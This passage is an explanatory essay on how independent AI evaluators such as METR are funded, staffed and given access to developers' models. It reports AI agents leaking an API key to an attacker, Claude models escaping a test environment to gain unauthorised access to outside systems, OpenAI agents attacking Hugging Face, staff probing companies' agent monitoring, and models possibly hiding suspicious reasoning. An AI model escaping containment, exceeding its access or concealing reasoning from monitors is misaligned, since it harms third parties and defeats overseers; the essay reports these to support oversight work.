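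The experiment also had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories, while frontier AI has a few developers and not many more qualified evaluators. Picking an evaluator at random gives less protection when there are only three to choose from and their staff know one another. An evaluator also needs time to learn how a developer trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where an auditor has to put work into understanding its client.

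Better reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the worst polluters. Without similar consequences for AI developers, better funding might produce more honest evaluations but not safer models. Central payment would not have given SecureBio more time with Astra, and it would do little for a nonprofit that already refuses developers' fees, because the nonprofit would still need developers' permission to test unreleased models.

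The central pool is also a limited precedent, because the researchers raised the money for the study and the factories did not pay for their audits under the new rules. The experiment supports separating auditors' pay from the companies they audit, but it didn't test whether companies would pay into a common fund or try to weaken it.

### Who pays, who selects and who can stop paying

People have proposed or tried six ways to fund evaluators and similar bodies. All of them, except perhaps an endowment, give someone the power to cut the funding.

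| Source of money | Who pays | Who selects the evaluator | Who can cut the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Foundations and individuals | Donors choose whom to fund | Each donor, when a grant ends |
| Endowment | Donors, once | Donors, once | Nobody, though a fall in the markets can shrink it |
| Government grant | Taxpayers | A public agency | The agency or the legislature |
| Voluntary industry pool | Companies that join | The pool's administrator | Any company, by leaving |
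| Compulsory levy | Every company the law covers | The levy's administrator | The legislature or the body that approves the fees |
| Trust funded by one company | That company | Trustees | The company, when the trust needs more money |

In the first three designs, the funder may choose an evaluator that no developer will admit.

An endowment gives the most freedom but needs a very large gift. At a spending rate of 4% a year, an evaluator with a $10 million annual budget needs $250 million. The $71 million that METR raised in six months would support less than $3 million of spending a year. An endowment invested in a broad stock index would also include shares in companies that develop AI. Nobody can withdraw the money, so it is hard to force an evaluator to improve if its work deteriorates.

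The other designs have precedents outside AI, most of which Kalkar and colleagues review as possible models. The closest to a compulsory levy is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The law requires companies and brokers to pay its fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. But the fees fund only the PCAOB itself, and companies still choose and pay their own auditors, so the market remains issuer-pays. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI and call separately for urgent work on other ways to pay the auditors themselves. A legal mandate does not guarantee that such a body will last. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the provision was dropped in the Senate.

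Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. The companies can't choose another reviewer if they dislike the agency's decision. But they run the clinical trials themselves, and the fees pay for officials to review the results. A similar system for AI could leave developers to produce most of the evidence, as they do today. Congress must renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates review deadlines with the industry. Companies as a group therefore have some influence over how the agency works, even though none can buy an approval.

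The Health Effects Institute studies the harm done by air pollution, with money from the Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, both independently of the sponsors. Having two funders with different interests makes it harder for either to steer the work, but the institute depends on both to keep paying. Its work is also easier to protect from funders' influence than the evaluation of AI models, because a study of exhaust fumes rarely determines whether a sponsor can launch a particular product.

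Clothing brands fund safety work in garment factories through the International Accord, which charges fees on a sliding scale. Brands that don't sign don't pay, a common weakness of voluntary funds. The brands mostly buy from factories that other companies own, so the factories' customers pay for the inspections. A similar fund for AI could collect from banks, hospitals and other large buyers of AI systems, who want to know whether the products work safely and have less reason than developers to prefer a lenient evaluator.

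Meta set up a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. The trust initially received $130 million over six years, which Meta cannot take back. The trust's legal entity holds the board members' contracts, and Meta can't have a member dismissed without the trustees' consent. These terms protect members who criticise Meta while the money lasts. But only Meta refills the trust, so the board becomes less independent as the money runs low. An evaluator funded this way might be tempted to delay its harshest report until after a renewal.

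### A voluntary fund for AI assessments

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a voluntary pool called the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on spending figures at the time, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large American company. Philanthropists could also contribute.

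The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding companies together and provide the initial money. A separate nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. This separation is partly meant to address antitrust concerns about competitors pooling their resources. The fund would set criteria for assessors, such as experience and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods. It would choose and pay an assessor for each company, and replace that assessor after a set period. Assessors could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

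The main advantage of such a fund is that companies could start it without waiting for legislation. Koivula and Tlaie point to a German precedent. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, and that association grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection. But a boiler owner stood to lose his own building and workers in an explosion, whereas much of the damage from a dangerous AI model could fall on people with no connection to its developer. Developers therefore have less reason to pay for strict inspections voluntarily.

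A company that expected a bad assessment could also leave the fund. If five companies paid equally and one left, the fund would lose 20% of its income. It would also lose its power to sanction that company, unless the company had signed a binding contract. The administrator might therefore prefer an assessor that members are comfortable with. Long contracts paid in advance would reduce the problem, but companies would have to agree to them.

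Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions, because a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company may have low capital spending even if it trains some of the most capable models. Counting spending on rented computing power as well would close most of this gap.

### A compulsory fund with a separate administrator

Kalkar and colleagues propose a law requiring companies to pay a fund administrator in advance. The requirement would apply first to frontier developers and later to companies that use AI in their own businesses. The administrator would use the money to hire licensed independent verification organisations. Neither the companies nor the verification organisations would have any part in governing the administrator.

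A separate oversight body would decide which evaluators qualify and check the quality of their work. The administrator would belong to this body but have its own governing structure. A publicly accountable authority would approve its budget and fees, and independent accountants would audit the fund each year and publish the results. The law would also have to cover unpaid bills, refunds, unused balances and what happens if the fund runs out of money.

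An allocation committee would oversee how work is assigned. Its members would serve fixed terms and step aside when they have conflicts of interest. Evaluators would bid by submitting detailed plans. The administrator would assess each bidder's plan, expertise, staffing and security before comparing prices, so that a cheap but inadequate bid could not win. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator would rotate the work among them or hold a competition. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but could not choose the replacement.

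The fund would pay evaluators in stages as they completed the work, with no bonus for favourable results or for finding more faults. The administrator would not see the findings. This suits AI better than the accuracy pay used in Gujarat, because there is often no second measurement that could show who was right. Evaluators would have an incentive to work hard because the oversight body would review the quality of their work. Its reviews would influence future assignments and could lead to an evaluator losing its licence.

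This design is closer than the voluntary fund to the full set of measures used in Gujarat, since it combines assignment, central payment and repeat tests. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that it also needs several institutions that do not exist yet. Because the administrator would sit inside the oversight body, a government that gained control of that body could decide both who may work as an evaluator and who gets paid. Only the administrator's separate governance would keep those two powers apart.

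### Following $100 million through the fund

If five developers had a combined revenue of $100 billion last year, a law imposing a 0.1% levy on that revenue would raise $100 million.

| Developer | Revenue | Levy |
|---|---|---|
| V | $45 billion | $45 million |
| W | $30 billion | $30 million |
| X | $15 billion | $15 million |
| Y | $8 billion | $8 million |
| Z | $2 billion | $2 million |
| Total | $100 billion | $100 million |

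The administrator sends the bills in January, before anyone has chosen an evaluator. If V refuses to pay, the administrator can take it to court and use reserves to keep the work going. The administrator then divides the money among the five budget accounts that Kalkar and colleagues propose. They do not set percentages, so the amounts here are invented.

| Account | What it pays for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
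| Core verification | Planned assessments and monitoring | $60 million |
| Protected reserve | Repeat tests and responses to incidents | $15 million |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Grants for training, reusable tests and better access | $10 million |
| Public reporting | Publication of combined findings | $5 million |
| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, audits and appeals | $10 million |

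In March, X tells the administrator that it will soon have a new model ready for testing. Four evaluators submit plans. The committee rejects one because it can't protect confidential material and another because its lead researcher owns shares in X and nobody else on its staff can take over. The other two plans are equally good and cost $3 million and $3.6 million, so the committee picks the cheaper one. X would have preferred the other evaluator but has no documented objection, so the assignment stands.

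The evaluator receives $0.9 million when it has collected its data, $0.9 million when it delivers evidence that others can inspect and $1.2 million when it submits its final assessment. It receives the full $3 million even if it finds that X's safeguards are easy to break, and X cannot delay payment to get the wording changed. The findings go to X and the oversight body, and to a regulator or court where necessary.

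At $3 million each, the core account pays for 20 assessments a year. But leading developers each release a new model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so the five companies would release about 30 a year. The administrator could assess only the riskiest releases, or spend an average of $2 million on each of the 30. If it assessed 20 and repeated one in five, as in Gujarat, and each repeat cost half the original price, the four repeats would cost $6 million and leave $9 million of the reserve for incidents.

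V supplies 45% of the money, nearly as much as the largest donor in the earlier example of an evaluator with four donors. The fund's income is almost as concentrated as that evaluator's, scoring 0.32 on the same measure compared with 0.345. But V has much less power than that donor because it cannot legally stop paying or send its money to a friendlier evaluator. The number of payers matters less than what each can do when it dislikes a report.

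A levy on revenue is easy to calculate but has gaps. A new company with no sales would pay nothing, even if it were training a highly capable model. A company that adds AI to its search engine or advertising business would have to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI, and would have an incentive to choose a low figure. Kalkar and colleagues would instead base fees on the expected work, with a sliding scale to protect smaller companies. This would match payments to costs more closely, but it would give companies more to argue about, such as whether an update is large enough to need a new assessment.

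### Whether levy money is a tie to the developers

Would METR still be able to say that it takes no funding from AI companies if it received $3 million from the levy?

A levy may not make evaluators independent, because the money still comes from developers, and in this example the largest of them supplies nearly half. Evaluators would also earn more as the industry grew, which could make them reluctant to recommend a pause in development. They would know that developers could lobby to lower the rate after a year of harsh reports. Critics who already object to METR's free tokens and social connections would probably also object to millions of dollars from the same companies.

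The opposite answer is that the levy is like a tax. Levin compared issuer-pays to a party in court paying the judge's salary, but companies that appear in court also help pay the judge through their taxes. Few people see this as a conflict of interest, because a company can't choose its judge or reduce her salary when it loses. On this view, a tie exists only if the payer can reward or punish the person it pays, and a developer could do neither through the levy.

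The second answer is more convincing for any single assessment, because neither X nor its evaluator gains financially by pleasing the other. The first is more convincing for the industry as a whole, because developers acting together might persuade legislators to cut the levy or appoint a weak administrator. Fixing the rate for several years would make that harder. It would also help if evaluators reported how much of their income comes from the levy and kept enough other funding to survive without it.

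An evaluator that refused levy money would still depend on donors, who can stop giving at any time, while companies have to pay the levy. An evaluator that received half its income from the levy and half from donors would be harder for either side to pressure. METR would have to reword its statement about funding, but it might become more independent than it is today.

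## Starting or enlarging an evaluation organisation

A fund that assigns evaluators to developers needs more than a handful of evaluators to choose from. Someone who wants to increase the number can found a new charity, spin a team out of a larger organisation, add technical staff to a consumer or civil-society group, set up a university centre, or pay an existing evaluator to grow.

### Five ways to begin

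The times below are rough estimates of how long a team of about ten would take to publish its first serious test.

| Option | Start-up time | Who controls it | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New charity | 12 to 18 months | Its own board | High, since it needs its own systems and managers | No track record to persuade developers |
| Spin-out | 6 months inside the host, then a year or more to separate | The host, then a new board | Moderate at first | Inherits the host's donors and critics |
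| Unit in a consumer or civil-society group | 6 to 12 months | The group's management | Moderate, since lawyers and press staff are already there | Hard to pay technical staff far more than their colleagues |
| University centre | 6 to 12 months | Academics, under university rules | Low | Staff turnover and open networks |
| Larger existing evaluator | 3 to 6 months | The existing board | High salaries, little set-up | More reliance on one organisation |

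A new charity chooses its own donors and rules, but a developer has little reason to trust it with an unreleased model. It can start by testing public models, which may cost very little. A small group that also runs AI safety mentorship programmes wrote 105 university-level mathematics problems in Spanish and tested models on them. According to *Our Experience Running Independent Evaluations on LLMs*, the group spent about $1,750 on prizes for a hackathon to write the problems and $290 on computing and other small costs. The group estimates that three full-time staff could repeat the work in three to four months, but at the salaries METR advertises, their time would cost around $300,000.

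By the time METR spun out of the Alignment Research Center, developers already knew its work. But critics still trace its links to Open Philanthropy through grants to the center.

Consumer groups have long tested products without the makers' permission. In 2025, the American group Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products and found that four had no meaningful safeguard against copying a person's voice without consent. This approach works for anything on sale, but it would be much harder to apply to unreleased models, which nobody can buy anonymously.

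Universities are well suited to studying public material. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) drew up 46 criteria for a good benchmark and scored 24 existing benchmarks against them. They found that most were better designed than implemented. Successful academic projects may become companies, though. Two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, founded LMArena in 2023 to compare the quality of models' answers. By January 2026 it was a company worth $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026).

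Enlarging an existing evaluator is the quickest option because it already has working systems and relationships with developers. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes between March and June, gave permanent jobs to some of its contractors and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. In the same months, METR made Hawk, its software for running large-scale evaluations, free for anyone to use, so a new evaluator can avoid some of the engineering that METR had to pay for. At least one government unit now uses Hawk.

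A donor who mainly wants more tests of unreleased models this year should probably give to an existing evaluator. Funding a new one is better for donors who worry that the field has too few independent evaluators and can accept a slower start.

### Charity, company or government institute

A founder also has to choose a legal form. Vals AI, which tests how well models do professional work such as legal research and financial analysis, shows how fast a company can grow. It raised $5 million in April 2024, according to Sacra's company profile, *Vals AI*. In *Series A*, co-founder Krishnan (2026) announced another $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, and wrote that revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025 and that the team had tripled in six months. He doesn't give the revenue itself, so it may still be small.

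Charities can't sell shares, but they can still raise large sums, as METR's $71 million in commitments shows. Charities and companies differ more in what their funders expect in return. Investors who want to multiply their money tenfold need Vals to be worth about $4 billion. To reach that value, Vals would have to sell far more of its services, and the obvious buyers include AI developers, whose system cards already cite its results. Krishnan doesn't break down revenue by customer, so readers can't tell how much comes from companies that Vals ranks.

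Andreessen Horowitz, the lead investor in Vals, has also invested in AI developers, including Mistral and xAI. In *Investing in Vals* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), the firm's partners compare Vals with Moody's, S&P and UL, which certifies product safety. Moody's and S&P are awkward examples, because before 2008 they gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

A company can offer shares to recruits who would otherwise join a developer, while a charity has to compete on cash pay and government institutes usually have to follow public pay rules. But a charity's mission is better protected, because its assets must generally remain in charitable use, whereas a company's owners can change its business or sell it, possibly to a developer.

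Only a government can give its evaluators legal power to demand access, although many government institutes have so far relied on voluntary agreements. They are also the most exposed to changes in policy. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new emphasis on national security and American competitiveness.

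Charities also have political troubles. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht expected opponents of AI regulation to publicise the funding and personal links between evaluators and the people who campaign for evaluations. Sacks's attack on METR fits this prediction. Leicht would prefer evaluators to be strictly commercial, less mission-driven, and to leave policy to others. Government institutes and civil-society groups with no stake in the industry would hire them and direct their work.

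Leicht's diagnosis is more convincing than his remedy. METR says on its *Careers* page that it helped propose frontier safety policies, which most major developers have since adopted, so it has a stake in a form of governance that depends on evaluations. But a commercial evaluator is only as independent as its customers, and the disinterested clients he has in mind would need large budgets. If they couldn't pay, developers would probably replace them. A charity could stay out of campaigning without changing its legal form.

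### Which organisation should build which test

One kind of organisation does not need to do everything. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from nine oversight regimes in other industries and finds that public bodies, or private assessors they appoint, tend to be more involved where risks are high and information is sensitive. Too much public involvement can make a regime less efficient.

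*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to develop a test: a government institute builds it alone, builds it with contractors, pays a third party to build it, or leaves it to the AI developer. The abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing among them, but only eight are numbered in the text.

Four criteria concern the risk:

- the expertise it requires
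- whether the work needs classified information
- how urgently somebody needs the test
- how strongly the builder's own incentives favour preventing the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model the builder needs
- what the test costs to develop
- what technical skills it requires
- how easily an outsider can verify that it works

Decision-makers first use the criteria to rule out organisations that could not build the test, then choose among the rest by speed and independence. For example, a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may need classified information and deep access to the model, so Thurnherr and colleagues would assign it to government. A test of whether a model helps a novice use published biology needs specialists but not classified information. For this test, they recommend paying several third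 parties to build versions, and possibly requiring developers to build some that others can verify.

Staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, which stand to gain from such funding, co-wrote the paper, but the distinction is still useful. A new charity without security clearances can still do valuable work on biological risks. The criteria are unweighted, however, so they don't resolve cases where the fastest organisation is also the least independent.

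### People, equipment and rules

Researchers are the largest expense. METR's job listing *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* offers a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, and a $21,000 bonus to anyone who refers the person hired. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* says very experienced researchers may earn much more. Benefits include daily lunch and dinner, help with moving to the San Francisco area and 21 weeks of parental leave. Older METR listings give lower ranges, including one of $158,000 to $276,000, but they are undated and may describe different jobs.

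Evaluators also need people who can keep building tests, because models soon become too capable for the old ones. In a 2026 listing, METR describes its best-known test as close to saturation and expects to be running the next version on models within 6 to 18 months. Computing costs grow with the number of models and repeated runs. In July 2026, the international network of government AI institutes published a guide for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026), which can help new teams avoid some mistakes and includes advice on drawing out a model's full abilities.

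Many tests also require human volunteers or paid experts. If an agent completes a programming task, for example, the evaluator may want to know how long a skilled programmer would take. Staff then have to recruit suitable programmers, check their work and pay them. An early list of vacancies at METR included a human data lead, an engineer for the human data pipeline and contractors to interact with models.

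Lawyers negotiate what the evaluator may see and publish, and what it can be sued for. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that uncertainty about liability could push new evaluators into exploitative contracts, and suggest that government institutes might temporarily take on some of the liability.

An evaluator should write its rules on owning shares in developers and on leaving to work for them before it hires anyone. Many of the best candidates will have worked for a developer and may own shares that they can't easily sell because the company is private. A complete ban on owning shares would exclude them. One compromise is to require staff to sell when they can and step aside from that developer's evaluations until then. The rule on job moves should apply from the first serious conversation with a developer, because by the time somebody resigns, they may have spent months evaluating their next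 employer.

### Two security incidents at METR

Evaluators are attractive targets for attackers because they may hold keys to unreleased models and confidential information about how developers train them. Security specialists are accordingly expensive. METR's job listing *Platform Engineer, Application Security* offers $328,000 to $579,000, more than the listed range for researchers. METR (2026) describes two incidents that show why it needs these specialists, though it believes that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

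In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, using a web app that AI had helped to write. The app was supposed to require a Google login, but a flaw silently disabled the check and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the app and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a developer's models, and the agent revealed it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker spent about $600,000 of credits on public models with the key.

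METR was slow to notice the theft because the developer had given the credits for free, so there was no bill, and the key had no spending limit. Staff were also used to running huge tests and seeing strange error messages. The theft makes it more plausible that METR's free tokens are worth millions of dollars, as Gyges claims, because the key allowed spending at a rate of about $10 million a year. METR's own use may be far lower.

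In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public services for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their passwords. The attackers seemed to want money and perhaps access to frontier models. After a tip-off, METR shut down nearly all its public services and internal access to sensitive data while it investigated.

Around the same time, a bug in METR's public website for reading test transcripts had exposed unpublished results in a database, including some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been stored there. METR took the service down with the others, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found it and received a reward. The attackers had probed the service earlier, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug.

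METR has since hired a security lead and moved its public services onto systems separate from its internal ones. It now reviews researchers' apps before they go public and has added spending alerts where possible. An outside security firm, Calif, checked METR's findings about the first incident and has been testing METR's defences.

METR wrote the account itself, and made minor wording changes prompted by several AI companies that saw it before publication. But it is detailed and often unflattering, which makes it useful to anyone setting up an evaluator. In both cases, the weakness was in a tool that made researchers' work easier, outside the systems METR guarded most closely. Strict controls on the most sensitive data probably limited the damage.

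Evaluators also have to keep the models they test from escaping the test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models reached the internet from or through a third party's test environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, by the commercial evaluator Irregular, describes the company's new precautions and its plan for guidance on running such tests safely. In an initial search of its evaluations, METR found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties.

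### A budget for 30 people

The budget below is for a hypothetical evaluator in the San Francisco area. The salaries for researchers, engineers and security staff are the midpoints of METR's advertised ranges, and the referral bonus is also METR's. Every other figure, including the number of people in each job, is an assumption.

| Item | Calculation | Annual cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 researchers and engineers | 18 × $350,000 | $6.30 million | Published pay range |
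| 2 security engineers | 2 × $453,500 | $0.91 million | Published pay range |
| Director | 1 × $350,000 | $0.35 million | Assumption |
| 2 lawyers | 2 × $250,000 | $0.50 million | Assumption |
| 2 managers of human testing | 2 × $180,000 | $0.36 million | Assumption |
| 2 policy and communications staff | 2 × $180,000 | $0.36 million | Assumption |
| 3 finance, hiring and office staff | 3 × $150,000 | $0.45 million | Assumption |
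| Payroll taxes and benefits | 20% of salaries | $1.85 million | Assumption |
| Computing and model use | At list price | $2.00 million | Assumption |
| Human test-takers | 200 tasks × 3 people × 8 hours × $100 | $0.48 million | Assumption |
| Outside security firm and equipment | Lump sum | $0.50 million | Assumption |
| Outside lawyers, insurance and accounts | Lump sum | $0.40 million | Assumption |
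| Office, meals and travel | 30 × $25,000 | $0.75 million | Assumption |
| Referral bonuses | 8 hires × $21,000 | $0.17 million | Published bonus, assumed number of hires |
| Contingency | 10% of the above | $1.54 million | Assumption |
| **Total** | | **$16.92 million** | |

Salaries, taxes and benefits make up about two-thirds of the total. The evaluator would need about $14.2 million if it paid its technical staff at the bottom of METR's ranges, and $19.6 million if it paid them at the top. Free model use could save up to $2.2 million, including the contingency, which makes it hard for evaluators to refuse.

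METR's $71 million would fund this organisation for a little over four years. The founder would also need a reserve of about $8.5 million to cover six months' spending. Charities' tax returns would be a better guide to costs than the assumptions used here, but a charity may have grown a lot since its latest return.

### Which risks to test

Thirty people can't test for everything. One guide to what others neglect is Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, who examined 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely from third parties. They looked for evaluations of seven subjects:

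- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

They scored how much detail was reported on each subject, from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third parties' averaged 2.64. Developers now also report less on some subjects than they used to. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early language models but only vaguely in its most recent release, and reporting on environmental costs fell significantly across the field after the third quarter of 2023.

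The researchers also interviewed ten people involved in developing models. One described bias as "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental effects because they don't want to look bad. The interviews were few and anonymous, but they suggest that at least some of the omissions are deliberate.

The gap between the two averages probably exaggerates how much better third parties are. Reuel and colleagues found most of the third-party work by searching for peer-reviewed papers on each subject, so these papers were likely to cover it in detail. A developer's report scored zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how fully a paper or report describes a test, not how good the test was.

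These results give some support to critics who think evaluation nonprofits concentrate too much on catastrophic risk. Bias, invasions of privacy and poor working conditions affect people now, and developers often tell the public little about them, while METR concentrates on loss of control. A donor could argue that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

But the study can't show that the balance is wrong, because it left out reports by METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute, whose subjects, such as biosecurity, fell outside its scope. Defenders of specialisation can also point to the third-party papers as evidence that academics already study bias and harmful content in detail, using models that anyone can access. Far fewer people can test whether an unreleased model would help with a cyberattack, and a biosecurity expert might not be much help with a study of stereotypes.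 Companies also have a commercial reason to test for offensive content, because it can embarrass them, and less reason to prevent disasters that would mostly harm others.

This defence works well for bias but less well for energy use and labour. Only about 8% of developers' reports covered the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and third parties published almost nothing on the subject, which they can't easily study without developers' records. Academics may lack the relationships to get such records, but four developers gave METR non-public information for its 2026 report on loss-of-control risks. A charity with similar relationships could ask for electricity data and contracts with labelling firms. That may be a better opening for a new evaluator than another test of stereotypes or loss of control.

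### Evaluators in countries with little infrastructure

A founder in Kampala or Nairobi faces a different version of these choices. Adan and colleagues applied a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence) to twelve African projects. Power means control of an evaluation's design and of its resources, as described above. Access means how long and on what terms the evaluator can use those resources. Adequacy covers the rigour of the test and how well it fits local conditions. The final step is to assess how much independence these arrangements allow.

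Adan and colleagues sort the projects into three groups according to who held each part of power.

| Pattern | Who designed the evaluation | Who controlled the resources | Projects | African participants' independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, sometimes with African input | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal where assessed |
| Dependent innovation | African-led teams | Outsiders, or the project ran no models | 5 | Partial, or limited to critique and analysis |
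| Constrained independence | African-led teams | African-led teams, fully or partly | 3 | Partial or high |

A study of fetal ultrasound shows that the cost of equipment isn't always the obstacle. Hospitals in five African countries supplied scans from 120 patients, and researchers in Barcelona trained and tested a model on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The study credits ten people from African institutions as co-authors for collecting images, but Adan and colleagues found no record that the African sites designed the study or analysed the data.

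The African research community Masakhane had more say over Uhura, a benchmark for which it translated two English tests into six African languages. Masakhane tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, partly with free credits from OpenAI, where several of the benchmark's co-authors worked. It could publish its findings, but either company could have cut off its access.

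Only two projects were highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda studied speech recognition with a foundation grant that paid for about 20 hours on advanced chips, which rent for a few dollars an hour. South African universities built SAfriSenti, a collection of more than 115,000 labelled tweets, using their own computers, paid cloud services and volunteers. A lack of money and volunteer time limited these projects, but no model provider could stop them.

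These two cases don't prove that controlling resources makes an evaluator independent. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that some link between the two was inevitable, because their definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. Sunbird also trained and tested its own models, which is easier to do independently than testing a product that belongs to OpenAI. An evaluator with little money can likewise work on models it can download and keep, though it will learn less about the most capable closed models.

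### Joint tests and who ran the models

International cooperation may not be an easier way to get access. The network of government AI institutes published three joint testing exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. According to Adan and colleagues, who recorded what each of the network's ten members did, the institutes that led each exercise also ran the main tests, and Singapore and the United Kingdom were among the leaders all three times.

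In the February exercise, Singapore ran two downloadable models in ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for the people judging the answers. Kenyan staff judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. By July, Kenya was designing tasks as well. Australia, France and South Korea also helped design the July exercise and, unlike Kenya, are recorded as running models in it.

Lack of money may not fully explain this, since Canada is a rich country and also has no record of running models in any of the exercises. It is unclear from the published reports whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had little choice. The European AI Office had the reverse role in July, running tests that others had designed.

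The division of work mattered for the results. In July, automated judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but Singapore controlled the scoring of Kenya's tasks. Nothing in the reports gives Kenya a right to change the scoring or rerun the tests. Kenya gained co-authorship and experience, but the leaders kept control of the platform and the rules.

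Adan and colleagues want each participant to lead at least one part of an exercise, including its scoring. Participants would receive models and computing power directly, on written terms lasting several years. They could publish separately and keep using the tools they had helped build. This would cost more, and results would be harder to compare if every institute scored answers its own way. Participants could make results easier to compare by all writing a common scoring guide together.

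Long-term funding matters as much as a larger role. All twelve African projects relied on temporary grants, credits or partnerships. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but there is no public record that it has dedicated computing power. None of the African benchmarking projects documented access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to influence the release decision.

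## Access to developers' systems and the right to publish

An evaluator with early access to a model may still be limited in what it can learn and publish. Developers decide which systems and records outsiders see, and they often want more control over publication when they show more. One way to compare levels of access is to ask how well each lets an evaluator judge whether a developer's AI agents would secretly work against the developer, and whether anyone would notice.

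### Five levels of access

Anyone can use the public product to give the model chances to lie or break rules, publish the results without asking permission, and let others repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But the public product comes with filters and hidden instructions, so an evaluator may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from these additions. The developer's staff may also be using a newer model that nobody outside the company has seen.

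Free use of a public model only lets evaluators run more tests. Early access to an unreleased model lets them investigate new questions, because the results can still influence the release. The developer may change the model after the tests, though. In 2023, METR's predecessor tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further), which might have revealed abilities that ordinary prompts missed. Even a perfect test just before release comes too late for some risks. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release, since the company's own staff may already be using them or someone may steal them.

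At the next level, the evaluator has access to the model's raw reasoning and to the models that the developer uses internally. Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. The full text can help an evaluator tell a mistake from deliberate deception, or notice reasoning about whether the model is being tested. It may still be misleading if the developer penalised suspicious reasoning during training, because the model may have learned to leave it out. The evaluator needs training records to check whether this happened.

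Evaluators can't always publish the model reasoning they read. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that the organization had redacted some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, details of a checklist of assurances, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions, but readers could not judge the missing extracts for themselves.

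Evaluators can learn how a company uses its models from its documents and staff. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk, METR (2025) obtained non-public evidence in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. An evaluator with this access can ask how many agents run without supervision and what the monitoring software records. But it has to know what to ask for, and it may not receive everything. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The work took six days over three visits instead of the planned two days, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

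Evaluators who work inside a company can test its defences directly. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents, and a METR employee and a Redwood employee later did the same at OpenAI. The testers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises, and METR published the results in March and October 2026. Such exercises come close to showing whether anyone would notice a misbehaving agent, but they leave out anything that the company puts off limits or that nobody recorded.

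### How METR produced the Frontier Risk Report

METR combined several levels of access in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which appeared in May, assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. The pilot had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
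2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a courtesy draft a week before publication.

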